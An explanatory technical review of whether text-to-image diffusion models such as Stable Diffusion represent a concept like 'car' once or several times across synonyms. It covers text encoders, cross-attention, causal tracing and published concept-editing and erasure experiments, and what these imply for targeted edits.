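# Multiple internal representations of common concepts in text-to-image models, and what they mean for targeted edits

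## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what "several representations" can mean

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Two well-known families are Stable Diffusion and the later FLUX. Much of the experimental evidence on this subject comes from Stable Diffusion's early versions, 1.4 and 1.5. A concept is anything the model can depict, such as an object, a landmark, a cartoon character or an artist's style. A wording is any text that refers to a concept, and most concepts have several. For example, "car" and "automobile" name the same thing. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that a banana can also appear in a prompt as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love".

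Developers sometimes need to change how a finished model draws one concept, because a fact has gone out of date or the owner of a character objects. Retraining the whole model for each request is too expensive, so they edit a small part of it, usually specifying the concept by a single name. If the pictures then change for "car" but not for "automobile", the edit may have been too narrow, or the model may hold the concept in several internal representations (states inside the networks that stand for the concept) and the edit reached only one of them. The second explanation is especially appealing for common concepts, since captions mention them in so many ways. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) suggests that common nouns resist removal because they appear so often in the training data.

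### From words to vectors

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 take this step and the next from CLIP, a pair of networks that match captions with images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. "Car" and "automobile" have different entries, so at this point nothing in the input marks them as related.

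The text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, called text embeddings, one for each position. According to *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023), a prompt in Stable Diffusion fills 77 positions with a start marker, the words, an end marker and padding. Each vector can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. In "a car in the rain", the vector at "car" contains nothing about the rain, while every later vector can contain information about the car. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) uses the end marker to steer its changes to the encoder because that marker can gather information from the whole prompt. Altering only the vector at "car" may therefore leave traces of the car in the vectors that follow.

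In each batch of N captioned images, CLIP's training increased the similarity between the N correct pairs of caption and image and decreased it for the N² − N incorrect pairs. People caption photographs of cars with either "car" or "automobile", so training should also make captions with one word more similar to captions with the other. But the comparison with the image uses only the vector at the end marker, while Stable Diffusion passes on the whole sequence of vectors. Training makes the other vectors more similar at most indirectly.

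### From noise to picture

The image network does the drawing. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, following a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to cut the cost of training. The training procedure takes a captioned image, compresses it, adds random noise, and adjusts the network so that it predicts that noise. The quantity to minimise is the denoising loss:

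$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here x is the image and y is its caption. The noise ε is a random sample from a normal distribution. The step t sets how much noise the latent contains, and z_t is the noisy latent of x at that step. The text encoder τ turns the caption into a sequence of text embeddings, τ(y). The image network ε_θ, with weights θ, estimates the noise. The double bars with the raised 2 give the squared length of the error, and 𝔼 is the average over images, captions, noise samples and steps.

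The formula does not refer to concepts. Better estimates lower the loss for a photograph captioned "car" and for one captioned "automobile", regardless of how the network computes them. The training objective therefore does not determine whether a model represents the concept once or twice, and only experiments can show which it does.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies the image network, removing some of the predicted noise each time. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. At each step, the model normally estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then enlarges the difference between the two estimates. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. In principle, it makes a concept such as "car" harder to remove, because it also enlarges any faint trace of a car that the prompt still produces.

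The prompt reaches the U-Net through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 such layers, by the count of Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In each layer one learned matrix turns every text embedding into a key and another turns it into a value, while the features of the half-finished picture supply the queries:

$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V$$

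Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and m is the length of a key. The softmax converts the match between a place in the picture and each token into weights that add up to one. The output O at that place is the weighted average of the tokens' values. Keys and values depend only on the text, so they stay the same across steps and pictures, which makes them a convenient place to intervene.

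For "car" and "automobile" to have the same effect on the picture, their paths through the model have to converge somewhere. The text encoder may give them nearly the same vectors. It may give them different vectors that the two matrices map to nearly the same keys and values. Or the keys and values may also differ, but later layers of the U-Net may treat them alike.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. It joins text and image tokens in a single attention operation, so information flows in both directions (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). The text embeddings therefore change from block to block along with the image (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*). In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer reads the same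 fixed embeddings.

Most current leading models are of this newer type, according to *TIDE* (2026), so a finding about where the representations of two wordings converge in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to them. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that FLUX.1 also receives each prompt in two forms, so even the single word "car" enters both as a sequence of token embeddings from T5, a text-only encoder, and as a single summary vector from CLIP.

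### What an edit is, and how researchers score it

An edit is a targeted change to a model's weights or activations that alters how the model draws one concept. An erasure is an edit meant to stop the model from drawing that concept. The target is the concept to change, and the anchor is the concept that replaces it. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, for example, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) redirected the target Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, to the anchor "cat" in Stable Diffusion.

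They ask for an anchor that is broader than the target or similar to it. For the target "car", the anchor could be "bicycle" or "vehicle". With "vehicle", though, the model may well still draw a car, and then nobody can tell whether the erasure worked. Fuchi and Takagi raise this doubt about an erasure of Monet's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that used "impressionism" as its anchor.

Three measures have become standard. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used versions of them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test changes to facts in language models, and Orgad and colleagues carried them over to pictures. For an erasure that someone makes with the word "car" and the anchor "bicycle", they come to this:

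- Efficacy is whether the edit works on the wording it was made with. "A car" should now give a bicycle.
- Generality is whether the edit carries over to other wordings. "An automobile" should give a bicycle too.
- Specificity is whether the edit leaves other concepts alone. "A truck" should still give a truck.

To test Stable Diffusion 1.4, Orgad and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt from different random noise, then used CLIP to decide which of two descriptions fitted each image better. The score is the share of images that CLIP matched to the desired description.

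Generality scores need careful interpretation because their prompts mix several kinds of variation. For an edit of "a dog", the benchmark of Orgad and colleagues lists "a puppy", "an angry dog", "a bulldog", "a chihuahua" and "a pixel art of a dog" as prompts that should change. Similar prompts for an edit of "a car" would include "a dented car", which still contains the edited word, "a taxi", which names a narrower kind of car, and "an automobile". Only "an automobile" tests whether the edit also applies to another name for the same thing, and an edit could fail on that prompt and still score well on average.

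The unedited model's own errors also limit how well an edit can score. Orgad and colleagues dropped 43 of their 147 test entries because Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew them poorly before any edit. For the other 104, they gave the unedited model prompts that spelled out the desired result, and it still passed only 94.72% of the generality tests. A small shortfall on "automobile" may therefore have nothing to do with the edit.

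### Three possibilities

How a successful edit of "car" should affect "automobile" depends on how the model represents the concept. The following division is a framework for interpreting experiments, not a published result.

1. Shared representation. The wordings differ only at the input. Somewhere along the way they reach the same internal state, and every later layer works from that state. An edit before the meeting point can miss "automobile". An edit after it should not, because nothing there distinguishes the two words any longer.
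2. Separate representations. Each wording leads to a state of its own, and the states stay apart through the network. An edit made with "car" can then miss "automobile" at any depth.
3. Distributed representation. The concept spreads over many components, each of which contributes a part. A local edit takes away one contribution, so it weakens every wording partly, "car" included.

An experiment by Kumari and colleagues on Stable Diffusion shows why the depth of an edit matters. They erased concepts by changing either only the embeddings in the text encoder or the key and value matrices in the U-Net. Small spelling mistakes in the prompt often brought the target back after the embedding edits, while the matrix edits held up better. This would make sense if the representations of a misspelt name and the correct one converge somewhere after the embeddings. However, the two edits also change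 different numbers of weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Shared and separate representations are best seen as two ends of a scale. Both words produce pictures of cars, so their paths through the model must converge by the time there is a picture. For a targeted edit, it matters how late they converge and whether any layer suitable for editing comes after that point.

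Distribution describes how a concept is spread across a model's components, not how it is worded, and it can occur with either of the other arrangements. It can also hold in one part of a model and not in another. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, traced concepts through Stable Diffusion and found them distributed across the U-Net but tied to a single site in the text encoder. Two wordings can still have different representations at a single site, since the same layer can produce different vectors for "car" and "automobile".

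An edit should affect a distributed concept differently from one with separate representations. If the concept of a car is distributed, the edit makes pictures of cars rarer or less car-like for both "car" and "automobile", by roughly similar amounts. If each word has its own representation, "car" can fail completely while "automobile" works as before. But a weak edit to a shared representation also partly weakens both words, so evidence for distribution has to come from edits shown to be strong enough where they act.

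### Why a missed synonym does not prove separate storage

After an edit, a model might draw a bicycle for "car" but still draw a car for "automobile". This could happen because the model has a separate representation for each word, or because it has a shared representation and the edit acted before the point where the two words reach it.

An edit can also be too narrow at the right depth. The method of Orgad and colleagues has a setting that penalises departures from the original weights. In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.4, they edited the model so that cows would appear on a beach. With a weak penalty, the change carried over to paintings of cows, but it also put goats on the beach. With a stronger penalty, the edit no longer affected goats, but it no longer affected paintings of cows either. The original model, including whatever representation of a cow it held, was the same each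 time, so the change in the edit alone was enough to stop it from reaching the paintings.

In a related account, Pham and colleagues describe a keyword as a narrow point estimate of a concept. They report that a model usually still draws the concept after they add noise to the prompt's embedding, so many neighbouring vectors lead to the same kind of picture. An edit fitted to "car" can miss "automobile" even if both words lie in the same region.

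Indirect descriptions are even weaker evidence. Given the prompt "a yellow fruit that monkeys love", a model with no remaining representation of bananas could perhaps produce something banana-like by combining what it has learned about yellow things, fruit and monkeys. A synonym such as "automobile" gives the model much less to build from, so it is a fairer test than a paraphrase.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the representation is shared, either. Arad and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that an edit of "a cat" extended to "kitten", and one of "apple" to "Granny Smith". These are names for narrower concepts, not synonyms, so an edit that carries over from "car" to "automobile" may have been broad enough to change two neighbouring representations. Checking specificity helps somewhat, because if the edit also changes trucks, breadth is the more likely explanation.

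Stronger evidence has to come from inside the model. Researchers can record the states that the two wordings produce at each layer, look for where they converge, and copy a state from one run into the other to see whether it has the same effect. If an edit after that point completely removed cars from images prompted with "car" but left them in images prompted with "automobile", there would be a serious case for separate representations.

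## How the text encoder represents different words for the same thing

The text encoder is the first place where "car" and "automobile" could acquire similar representations. CLIP's encoder first looks up each token in a table of fixed vectors, so "car" starts with the same vector in every prompt. Attention layers then add information from the preceding tokens. As White and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Schrödinger's Bat*, the final encoding therefore represents a word as used in a particular sentence, not the word in general. A comparison of "car" with "automobile" is fair only if the rest of the prompt stays the same.

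### Why the end of the prompt matters

A word's own vector is a small part of what the image network receives. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions by repeating the end marker, and each repetition gets its own vector. If every word in "a car in the rain" is one token, the 77 positions contain one start marker, five words and 71 end markers. Only the start marker and "a" come before "car", so the other 75 positions can all contain information about the car.

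Chen and colleagues tested the end positions with a prompt that implied an attribute of a person without using the usual keyword for it. They set the cross-attention weights of more and more end positions to zero. When the weights of all the end positions were zero, the picture still showed a person but not the attribute. Leaving only one or two positions active was enough to bring the attribute back. The vectors at these positions were also very similar to one another, which would explain why one or two are enough. However, the test is only an illustration with one type of prompt, and zeroing most of the positions may also weaken the text's total influence on the picture.

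These near-copies aren't separate representations of a concept, because they all come from one wording. Whether synonyms have separate representations depends on whether the end positions after "automobile" have the same vectors as those after "car". An editing experiment by Chen and colleagues gives indirect evidence that the vectors differ. They changed the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop it from producing sexual images, then tried 931 prompts collected from users. Before any editing, a detector found such images for 34.69% of the prompts. An edit fitted to the keywords' vectors reduced this to 22.8%, and one fitted to the vector at the first end marker reduced it to 5.05%.

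The better result depended on varying the wordings used to make the edit, which combined 20 synonyms with 15 sentence templates. The figure was 19.87% with only one synonym and 25.03% with only one template. If the end marker had the same vector for every synonym, one synonym should have been enough. The vector seems to depend on the choice of word, and at least as much on the sentence around it. But the test prompts differed in many other ways, so these figures can't show how far apart the vectors for two synonyms are.

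### Distance between wordings

A more direct approach is to measure the distance between vectors. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) did this in *CRCE* for the word "dog", as part of a study of erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a language model to list 15 wordings that an erasure of "dog" should also cover, such as "pooch" and "guide dog", and 15 other concepts that it should spare, such as "cat" and "wolf". Then they compared CLIP's vector for each with its vector for "dog". They report both the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and the straight-line distance d. For vectors of length one, these always give the same ranking:

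$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

The distance between "cat" and "dog" is 0.419. Eleven of the 15 dog wordings are further from "dog" than that, including "guide dog" at 0.539 and "hound" at 0.570. "Puppy" is the same distance away as "cat", to four decimal places. A cut-off that included all 15 dog wordings would also include "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat", while one that excluded "cat" would keep only "family dog", "pet dog" and "pooch".

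Most of these wordings aren't synonyms, which makes the result less surprising. "Guide dog" names a kind of dog, so its vector should differ from that of "dog". "Pooch" is the closest to a true synonym, yet at 0.408 it is only slightly closer to "dog" than "cat" is. The form of the wording also affects the distance. "Domestic cat" is at 0.598, much farther from "dog" than "cat" is, although both normally refer to the same animal. The study covers only one target word, but one clear failure is enough to show that no general cut-off can identify the wordings of a concept.

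The representations of "dog" and "pooch" might still become similar very early in the image network, because the network never uses this distance directly. Suppose a and b are the vectors at the same position in two prompts, and W is the key or value matrix of a cross-attention layer. The resulting keys or values differ by W(a − b). W can shrink some parts of a difference and enlarge others, so two words that are no closer than "dog" and "cat" in CLIP's space could have almost the same keys and values. The distance between keys or between values would be more informative about edits to those layers.

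### Whether both wordings produce the concept

Two wordings can only share a representation of a concept if the model draws the concept for both. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) checked this for Stable Diffusion in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They collected possible synonyms from ChatGPT, a thesaurus and an image search, and generated pictures for each one with the unedited model. ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset, then classified the pictures. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of pictures for which its best guess was the target category. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the target was among its five best guesses. Bui and colleagues kept the synonyms with a top-5 accuracy above 50%. Their results for two of the targets were:

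| Target category | Wording in the prompt | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | church | 84.4 | 100 |
| Church | chapel | 80.0 | 100 |
| Church | minster | 87.5 | 100 |
| Church | cathedral | 50.0 | 100 |
| Church | basilica | 32.5 | 100 |
| English springer | English springer | 92.4 | 97.8 |
| English springer | springer spaniel | 95.0 | 100 |
| English springer | English cocker spaniel | 32.5 | 77.5 |
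| English springer | Welsh springer spaniel | 2.5 | 72.5 |

"Chapel" did almost as well as "church" on both measures. "Basilica" had the same perfect top-5 accuracy, but the classifier's best guess was "church" for only about a third of its pictures. Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure because ImageNet contains many similar categories. When Bui and colleagues classified 500 pictures generated from "church", "monastery" was among the ten best guesses for 445 of them. "Welsh springer spaniel" passed the 50% threshold as a synonym for "English springer", although they are different breeds.

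The check shows that the unedited model responds to a wording with pictures that a classifier labels as the target. So if "chapel" stops producing churches after an edit erases "church", the edit is responsible. But the check can't show whether the two words share a representation inside the model, or even whether they are synonyms, because the classifier only receives the finished pictures.

Comparing an edited model with the unedited one matters even more for indirect descriptions. Xue and colleagues tested unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on names and alternative wordings, and used a vision-language model to judge whether each picture showed the target. For celebrities, the success rate was 90.90% with the name but only 17.94% with a set of descriptions such as "Top Gun pilot actor" for Tom Cruise. For fictional characters, it fell from 88.33% to 30.13%. For objects, it rose from 83.33% with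 the usual name to 91.60% with the alternatives. If an edited model doesn't draw Tom Cruise for "Top Gun pilot actor", the edit may therefore not be the cause.

### Overlap in the picture

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, looked for synonyms by measuring where in a picture two words have an effect. They worked with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different CLIP text encoder from versions 1.4 and 1.5. Their test set consists of 132 prompts written by language models, each with a pair of synonyms in the same sentence. For each word y and each small region x of the resulting picture, they estimated how much more probable the word makes that region:

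$$i(y;x) = \log p(x\mid y) - \log p(x)$$

The information that a word provides about a region of the image is estimated from the image network's noise predictions. The more the word changes the predicted noise in that region, across many noise levels, the more information it provides.

From this they calculated the redundancy of two words, y₁ and y₂, which should measure the information that both provide:

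$$r(y_1,y_2;x) = \min_k\left[-\log p(y_k)\right] - \min_k\left[-\log p(y_k\mid x)\right]$$

The index k is 1 or 2, and each minimum is the smaller of the two words' values. A word's surprise, −log p(y), is larger for less probable words. The probabilities come from BERT, a language model. Once the region is known, the remaining surprise is −log p(y) − i(y;x), so a word that provides much information about a region has little surprise left there.

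The redundancy map for "bed" and "mattress" highlighted the bed in the picture, and the one for "cube" and "cuboid" highlighted the object both words referred to. Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model treats the words in each pair as similar in meaning. In their main text, they base this on these two maps and don't report a score across all 132 prompts.

The conclusion is weaker than it appears, because a bright region doesn't guarantee that both words had an effect there. When two words are equally probable, the formula gives the larger of their two amounts of information. Suppose "bed" and "mattress" both have a surprise of 5, and each provides 2 units of information about a region, leaving a surprise of 3. The redundancy is 5 − 3 = 2. If "mattress" instead provides no information, the remaining surprise is 3 for "bed" and 5 for "mattress". The smaller value is still 3, so the redundancy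 is still 2.

Even a perfect measure of overlap would not establish whether the model represents two words the same way. "Bed" and "mattress" could lead to quite different vectors, keys and values, each of which makes a bed more likely in the same part of the picture. The map would look the same as it would if the words shared an internal state, because it shows where their effects appear but not how the model produces them.

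Words with different meanings can also have high redundancy. When a prompt asked for a cat and an elephant, the model fused them into one animal, and the map highlighted the fused area. Zawar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model confuses the two concepts. That may be right for the animals, but it doesn't explain some of their other results well. On a scale from 0 to 1, "male" and "doctor" had a redundancy of 0.871, which they interpret as gender bias. In another prompt, they found high redundancy for "mouse", and the picture hardly changed when they removed the word and kept "laptop". A laptop and a mouse often appear together, and that association is enough to make one word redundant.

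### One word for several concepts

Ambiguous words are the reverse of synonyms, because one word has several meanings. When a prompt contains "bat", Stable Diffusion sometimes draws both a baseball bat and an animal in one picture. White and Cotterell explain this by treating the vector at "bat" as a sum of components, one for each meaning, and the image network draws both.

White and Cotterell first tested whether the image network can handle summed encodings. They encoded two prompts separately, such as "cat" and "tree", averaged the encodings, and generated 30 pictures from the average. Across the pairs they report, 41.5% of the pictures contained both objects and 3.3% contained neither. They had selected pairs for which the method worked, so these percentages don't apply to word pairs in general. "Cat" and "dog", for example, produced a hybrid animal. They suggest that similar concepts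 may use overlapping parts of the vector space, which fits the short distance that Xue and colleagues measured between these two words.

They then looked for the components of single words. For "bat", they wrote sets of three similar prompts, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and compared the vectors at "bat". The differences gave them an approximate direction for each meaning. To make the model draw the sports equipment, they replaced the animal component of the vector with the sports one. This moved the pictures towards the intended meaning for "bat" and for other ambiguous words, including "crane", "seal" and "trunk". These predicted changes in the pictures are the evidence that the components correspond to meanings, since any vector can be split mathematically along chosen directions.

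White and Cotterell changed only the vector at the ambiguous word, left the end positions as they were, and found that this can determine what the model draws. The silencing test by Chen and colleagues showed that the end positions can be enough to produce an attribute. Together, these results indicate that neither part of the encoding controls the picture alone.

Sums also suggest a possible arrangement for synonyms that lies between shared and separate representations:

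$$v_{\text{car}} = c + u_{\text{car}}, \qquad v_{\text{automobile}} = c + u_{\text{automobile}}$$

Here c is the component that both vectors share for the concept, and each u is a remainder specific to the word, such as a tendency towards older cars for "automobile". An edit to "car" that acts only on c would carry over to "automobile". An edit fitted to the whole vector of "car" would also depend on its remainder, so it would carry over only in part. White and Cotterell didn't test synonyms, so this decomposition is a hypothesis. Their procedure could be used to test it by estimating c from "car" and removing it from "automobile".

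### One concept from several words

A concept can also be approximated with words that don't name it. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024) developed a method called Conceptor for this in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, and applied it to Stable Diffusion. Conceptor works with the fixed vectors in the encoder's lookup table, before the attention layers. It builds an artificial token w* from vocabulary entries:

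$$w^{*} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Each w_i is the vector of one entry, and α_i is its weight. To find a concept's weights, Chefer and colleagues generated 100 pictures of it and trained a small network to assign a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 entries. The training minimises the denoising loss on those pictures, so that the artificial token leads the model to reproduce them. An added penalty concentrates the mixture in the n = 50 entries with the largest weights.

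The mixtures contain some unexpected entries. The one for "president" includes "Trump", and when Chefer and colleagues removed that entry, the man in the picture looked more like Barack Obama. The one for "crane" includes "stork", and reducing the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the machine in the picture, although no bird was visible. This agrees with the finding that one word can contribute several meanings at once. The team also reduced the mixtures to the few entries that mattered for a particular picture, which for one picture of a snake were "twisted" and "gecko".

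As with the indirect description of a banana, the model may still generate a snake from "twisted" and "gecko" after an erasure aimed at the word "snake", even if it has no second representation of a snake. Conceptor can't establish how the model stores a concept, because it can only express its results in vocabulary entries. It would return a list of words even for a concept that the model represents as a single unit.

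### Encoders other than CLIP

All of these measurements come from versions of Stable Diffusion with a CLIP text encoder. The results may not carry over to T5, the text-only encoder that FLUX.1 uses alongside CLIP, because T5 was trained without photographs that could link "car" to "automobile". It could learn that the words are related because they occur in similar sentences, but so do "dog" and "cat", so nearby vectors might be an equally poor sign that two words mean the same thing.

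Unlike CLIP's text encoder, T5's takes in context from both directions. The prompt's content can therefore spread to every token, including those before the word that names the concept, so a test that silences only the end positions would miss most of that content.

A direct comparison would put "car", "automobile" and a control such as "truck" in turn into the same sentence and measure the distances between their vectors at every layer. For FLUX.1, it would have to cover both encoders, because "car" and "automobile" could be close together in CLIP's summary vector and far apart in T5's sequence, or the other way round. An edit to one encoder's output would also leave the other's unchanged.

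## Finding the layers that carry a concept

Even if the text encoder represents two wordings of a concept differently, later layers may process them similarly. To find which parts of a model matter for a concept, researchers compare a run whose prompt contains the concept with one whose prompt doesn't, then copy internal values from one run into the other. If changing a single layer this way restores or removes the concept, that layer is a candidate for an edit.

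### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts in language models, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "a photo of a dog in a forest", the procedure has four steps:

1. In the clean run, the model draws the prompt as usual. The researchers keep the activations of each layer (the numbers it outputs) at every denoising step.
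2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for "dog", and the picture no longer follows that part of the prompt.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but they overwrite the activations of one layer with those from the clean run at every step.
4. They measure how far this layer brought the picture back, then repeat the third step with another layer.

The measurement uses the CLIP-Score S, which rates how well a picture matches a caption:

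$$\text{effect}(a) = \left|\,S(x_a, c) - S(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\,\right|$$

Here c is the caption, x_corr is the corrupted picture, and x_a is the picture after restoring layer a. Since x_corr is the same for every layer, Basu and colleagues ranked the layers by S(x_a, c) alone. To set the threshold for a "causal" layer, they had people look at ten prompts per attribute and mark the layers whose restoration made the picture fit the caption again. The threshold was the lowest average score among those layers. The main test covered 168 prompts for objects, 560 each for styles and colours, and 56 for actions.

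The U-Net has 70 layers by the study's count. Causal layers were found in all three parts of the network, most densely in the part that enlarges the picture again. Which layers were causal depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, which passes information between positions in the picture, could restore an artist's style but not an object, a colour or an action. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. One of the causal layers for objects was a ResNet block, which processes the picture's features without using the prompt.

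Basu and colleagues were surprised that most cross-attention layers were not causal, even though the prompt enters the U-Net only through these layers. The design of the test may explain this. Restoring one of the 16 cross-attention layers leaves 15 that still receive the noisy prompt, and the restored layer's effect may be too weak to outweigh theirs.

Each causal layer could restore the concept alone. The concepts have been described as distributed across the U-Net, but if each layer held only a part of a concept, no single layer would be enough to restore it. The model may hold several copies of the concept, or the same information may pass through these layers one after another. A long list of causal layers is therefore not evidence of several representations.

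Another experiment is consistent with the idea that earlier layers pass information to later ones. Basu and colleagues restored the ResNet block and replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The objects still appeared in the examples they show. By that point, the activations contain enough information about the picture for the later layers to continue without the prompt. An edit that removed cars from these activations might work for both "car" and "automobile", since the later layers would no longer depend on either word. But it would be difficult to make, because the same activations contain information about everything else in the picture.

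### One site in the text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Basu and colleagues restored one of these 24 layers at a time, at one token position at a time. For objects, styles, colours and actions, this worked only at the first self-attention layer and the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". They found the same site in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder has 46 layers.

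This site may be early because a repair in the first block can still reach later token positions, including the end markers, through the other 11 blocks. By the fifth block, those positions have already taken in the noise. But this doesn't explain why restoring the first feed-forward layer, which comes immediately after this site, didn't work.

Such an early site is a poor place to edit when synonyms matter. "Car" and "automobile" start from different vectors, and the encoder has hardly processed them by the first self-attention layer. Even if tracing points to the same layer for both words, their vectors there could still be very different.

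Basu and colleagues then tested whether the site was useful for editing. Their method, DiffQuickFix, recalculates one matrix of a self-attention layer so that the vector for a target such as R2D2 gives the output for an anchor such as "robot". It changed styles, objects and facts as intended when applied to the first self-attention layer, but left the pictures mostly unchanged when applied to any of the other 11. The comparison didn't include the feed-forward layers.

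### The conflicting result for "Snoopy"

Fuchi and Takagi reached a different conclusion with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tried to erase the cartoon dog Snoopy by updating different parts of the text encoder. Changing the first self-attention layer didn't work, whether they updated only the matrix that DiffQuickFix changes or all four matrices. When they updated the feed-forward layers of all 12 blocks, Snoopy disappeared by the end of training. He disappeared sooner when they also updated the last self-attention layer. They infer that the encoder stores its knowledge mainly in the feed-forward layers, as earlier studies had suggested for language models.

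The editing procedure is the most likely explanation for the disagreement. The concept can't explain it, because Snoopy was also among the objects that Basu and colleagues erased through the first self-attention layer. The encoder is an unlikely explanation, because versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same one, and Snoopy stayed erased when Fuchi and Takagi moved their edited encoder from version 1.5 to version 1.4.

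DiffQuickFix solves an equation for the new matrix. A penalty discourages large changes, but the solution can still be far from the old matrix if turning the target's output into the anchor's requires it. Fuchi and Takagi instead used gradient ascent, which changes the weights in small steps that increase the denoising loss on four pictures of the target. With two pictures per step and five passes through the set, training took ten steps. At their learning rate of 0.00001, each weight could change by roughly 0.0001 in total.

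The feed-forward layers also have more weight matrices, with 24 across the encoder's 12 blocks (two in each), while the first self-attention layer has four. Small changes in all 12 blocks can add up as the prompt passes through the encoder, so the feed-forward layers had an advantage even if no single layer mattered much.

The two results are therefore compatible. Editing the first self-attention layer may work well for one large, precisely calculated change but poorly for a small one. Fuchi and Takagi's result is also less certain, since it is based on one concept and their visual judgement of the pictures. A fair comparison would apply the same method, with changes of the same size, to each layer separately, including single feed-forward layers.

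Even then, a successful edit wouldn't show that the layer stores the concept. The edits in both studies stopped the prompt from using whatever the U-Net had learned about Snoopy's appearance, but they didn't remove it, because the U-Net's weights stayed the same.

### Where tracing breaks down

Only some models have a single causal site in the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer systems, including SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5 as its text encoder. Neither had such a site. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

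They conclude that a single site appears only when a model's sole text encoder is a CLIP encoder. SDXL combines two CLIP-type encoders, so repairing one may leave the other's output corrupted. In T5, noise in "dog" can also reach the words before it, so repairing one position may not be enough. These explanations are plausible, but the tracing experiments don't test them.

Causal tracing tests whether one layer is sufficient to restore a concept when the prompt is damaged at every other layer. A layer could be necessary for the concept and still fail this test, so SDXL and DeepFloyd may still have layers that are especially important for a concept, even though causal tracing failed to find them.

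### Changing the prompt for a few layers

The same team developed LocoGen to find which layers are necessary for a concept. It gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives a few neighbouring layers a replacement, such as "a painting". If the style disappears from the image, those few layers were needed to produce it.

LocoGen tries every group of m neighbouring layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so there are 15 groups of two. For styles and objects, the best group is the one whose pictures match the original prompt least well. For facts, it is the one whose pictures most closely match the replacement prompt, such as "Joe Biden" in place of "the President of the United States". The team chose the smallest m that had a clear effect. For Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP-Score fell until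 m reached two and then levelled off.

The table gives the first layer of the best group, using the paper's layer numbering. The groups contained two to five layers, depending on the model.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Varies with the prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president |

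SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so even a group of five is a small part of the network. OpenJourney is similar to Stable Diffusion 1.5 but had further training on pictures from another generator, Midjourney. Basu and colleagues take the matching layers as a sign that the location depends more on a model's architecture than on its training data. However, further training may leave the existing arrangement in place, so the match doesn't show whether architecture or training data matters more.

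The objects tested were R2D2, Snoopy, Nemo and "cat". Three of the four are film or cartoon characters, so the layers listed for "objects" may not be the ones that matter for a common object such as a car.

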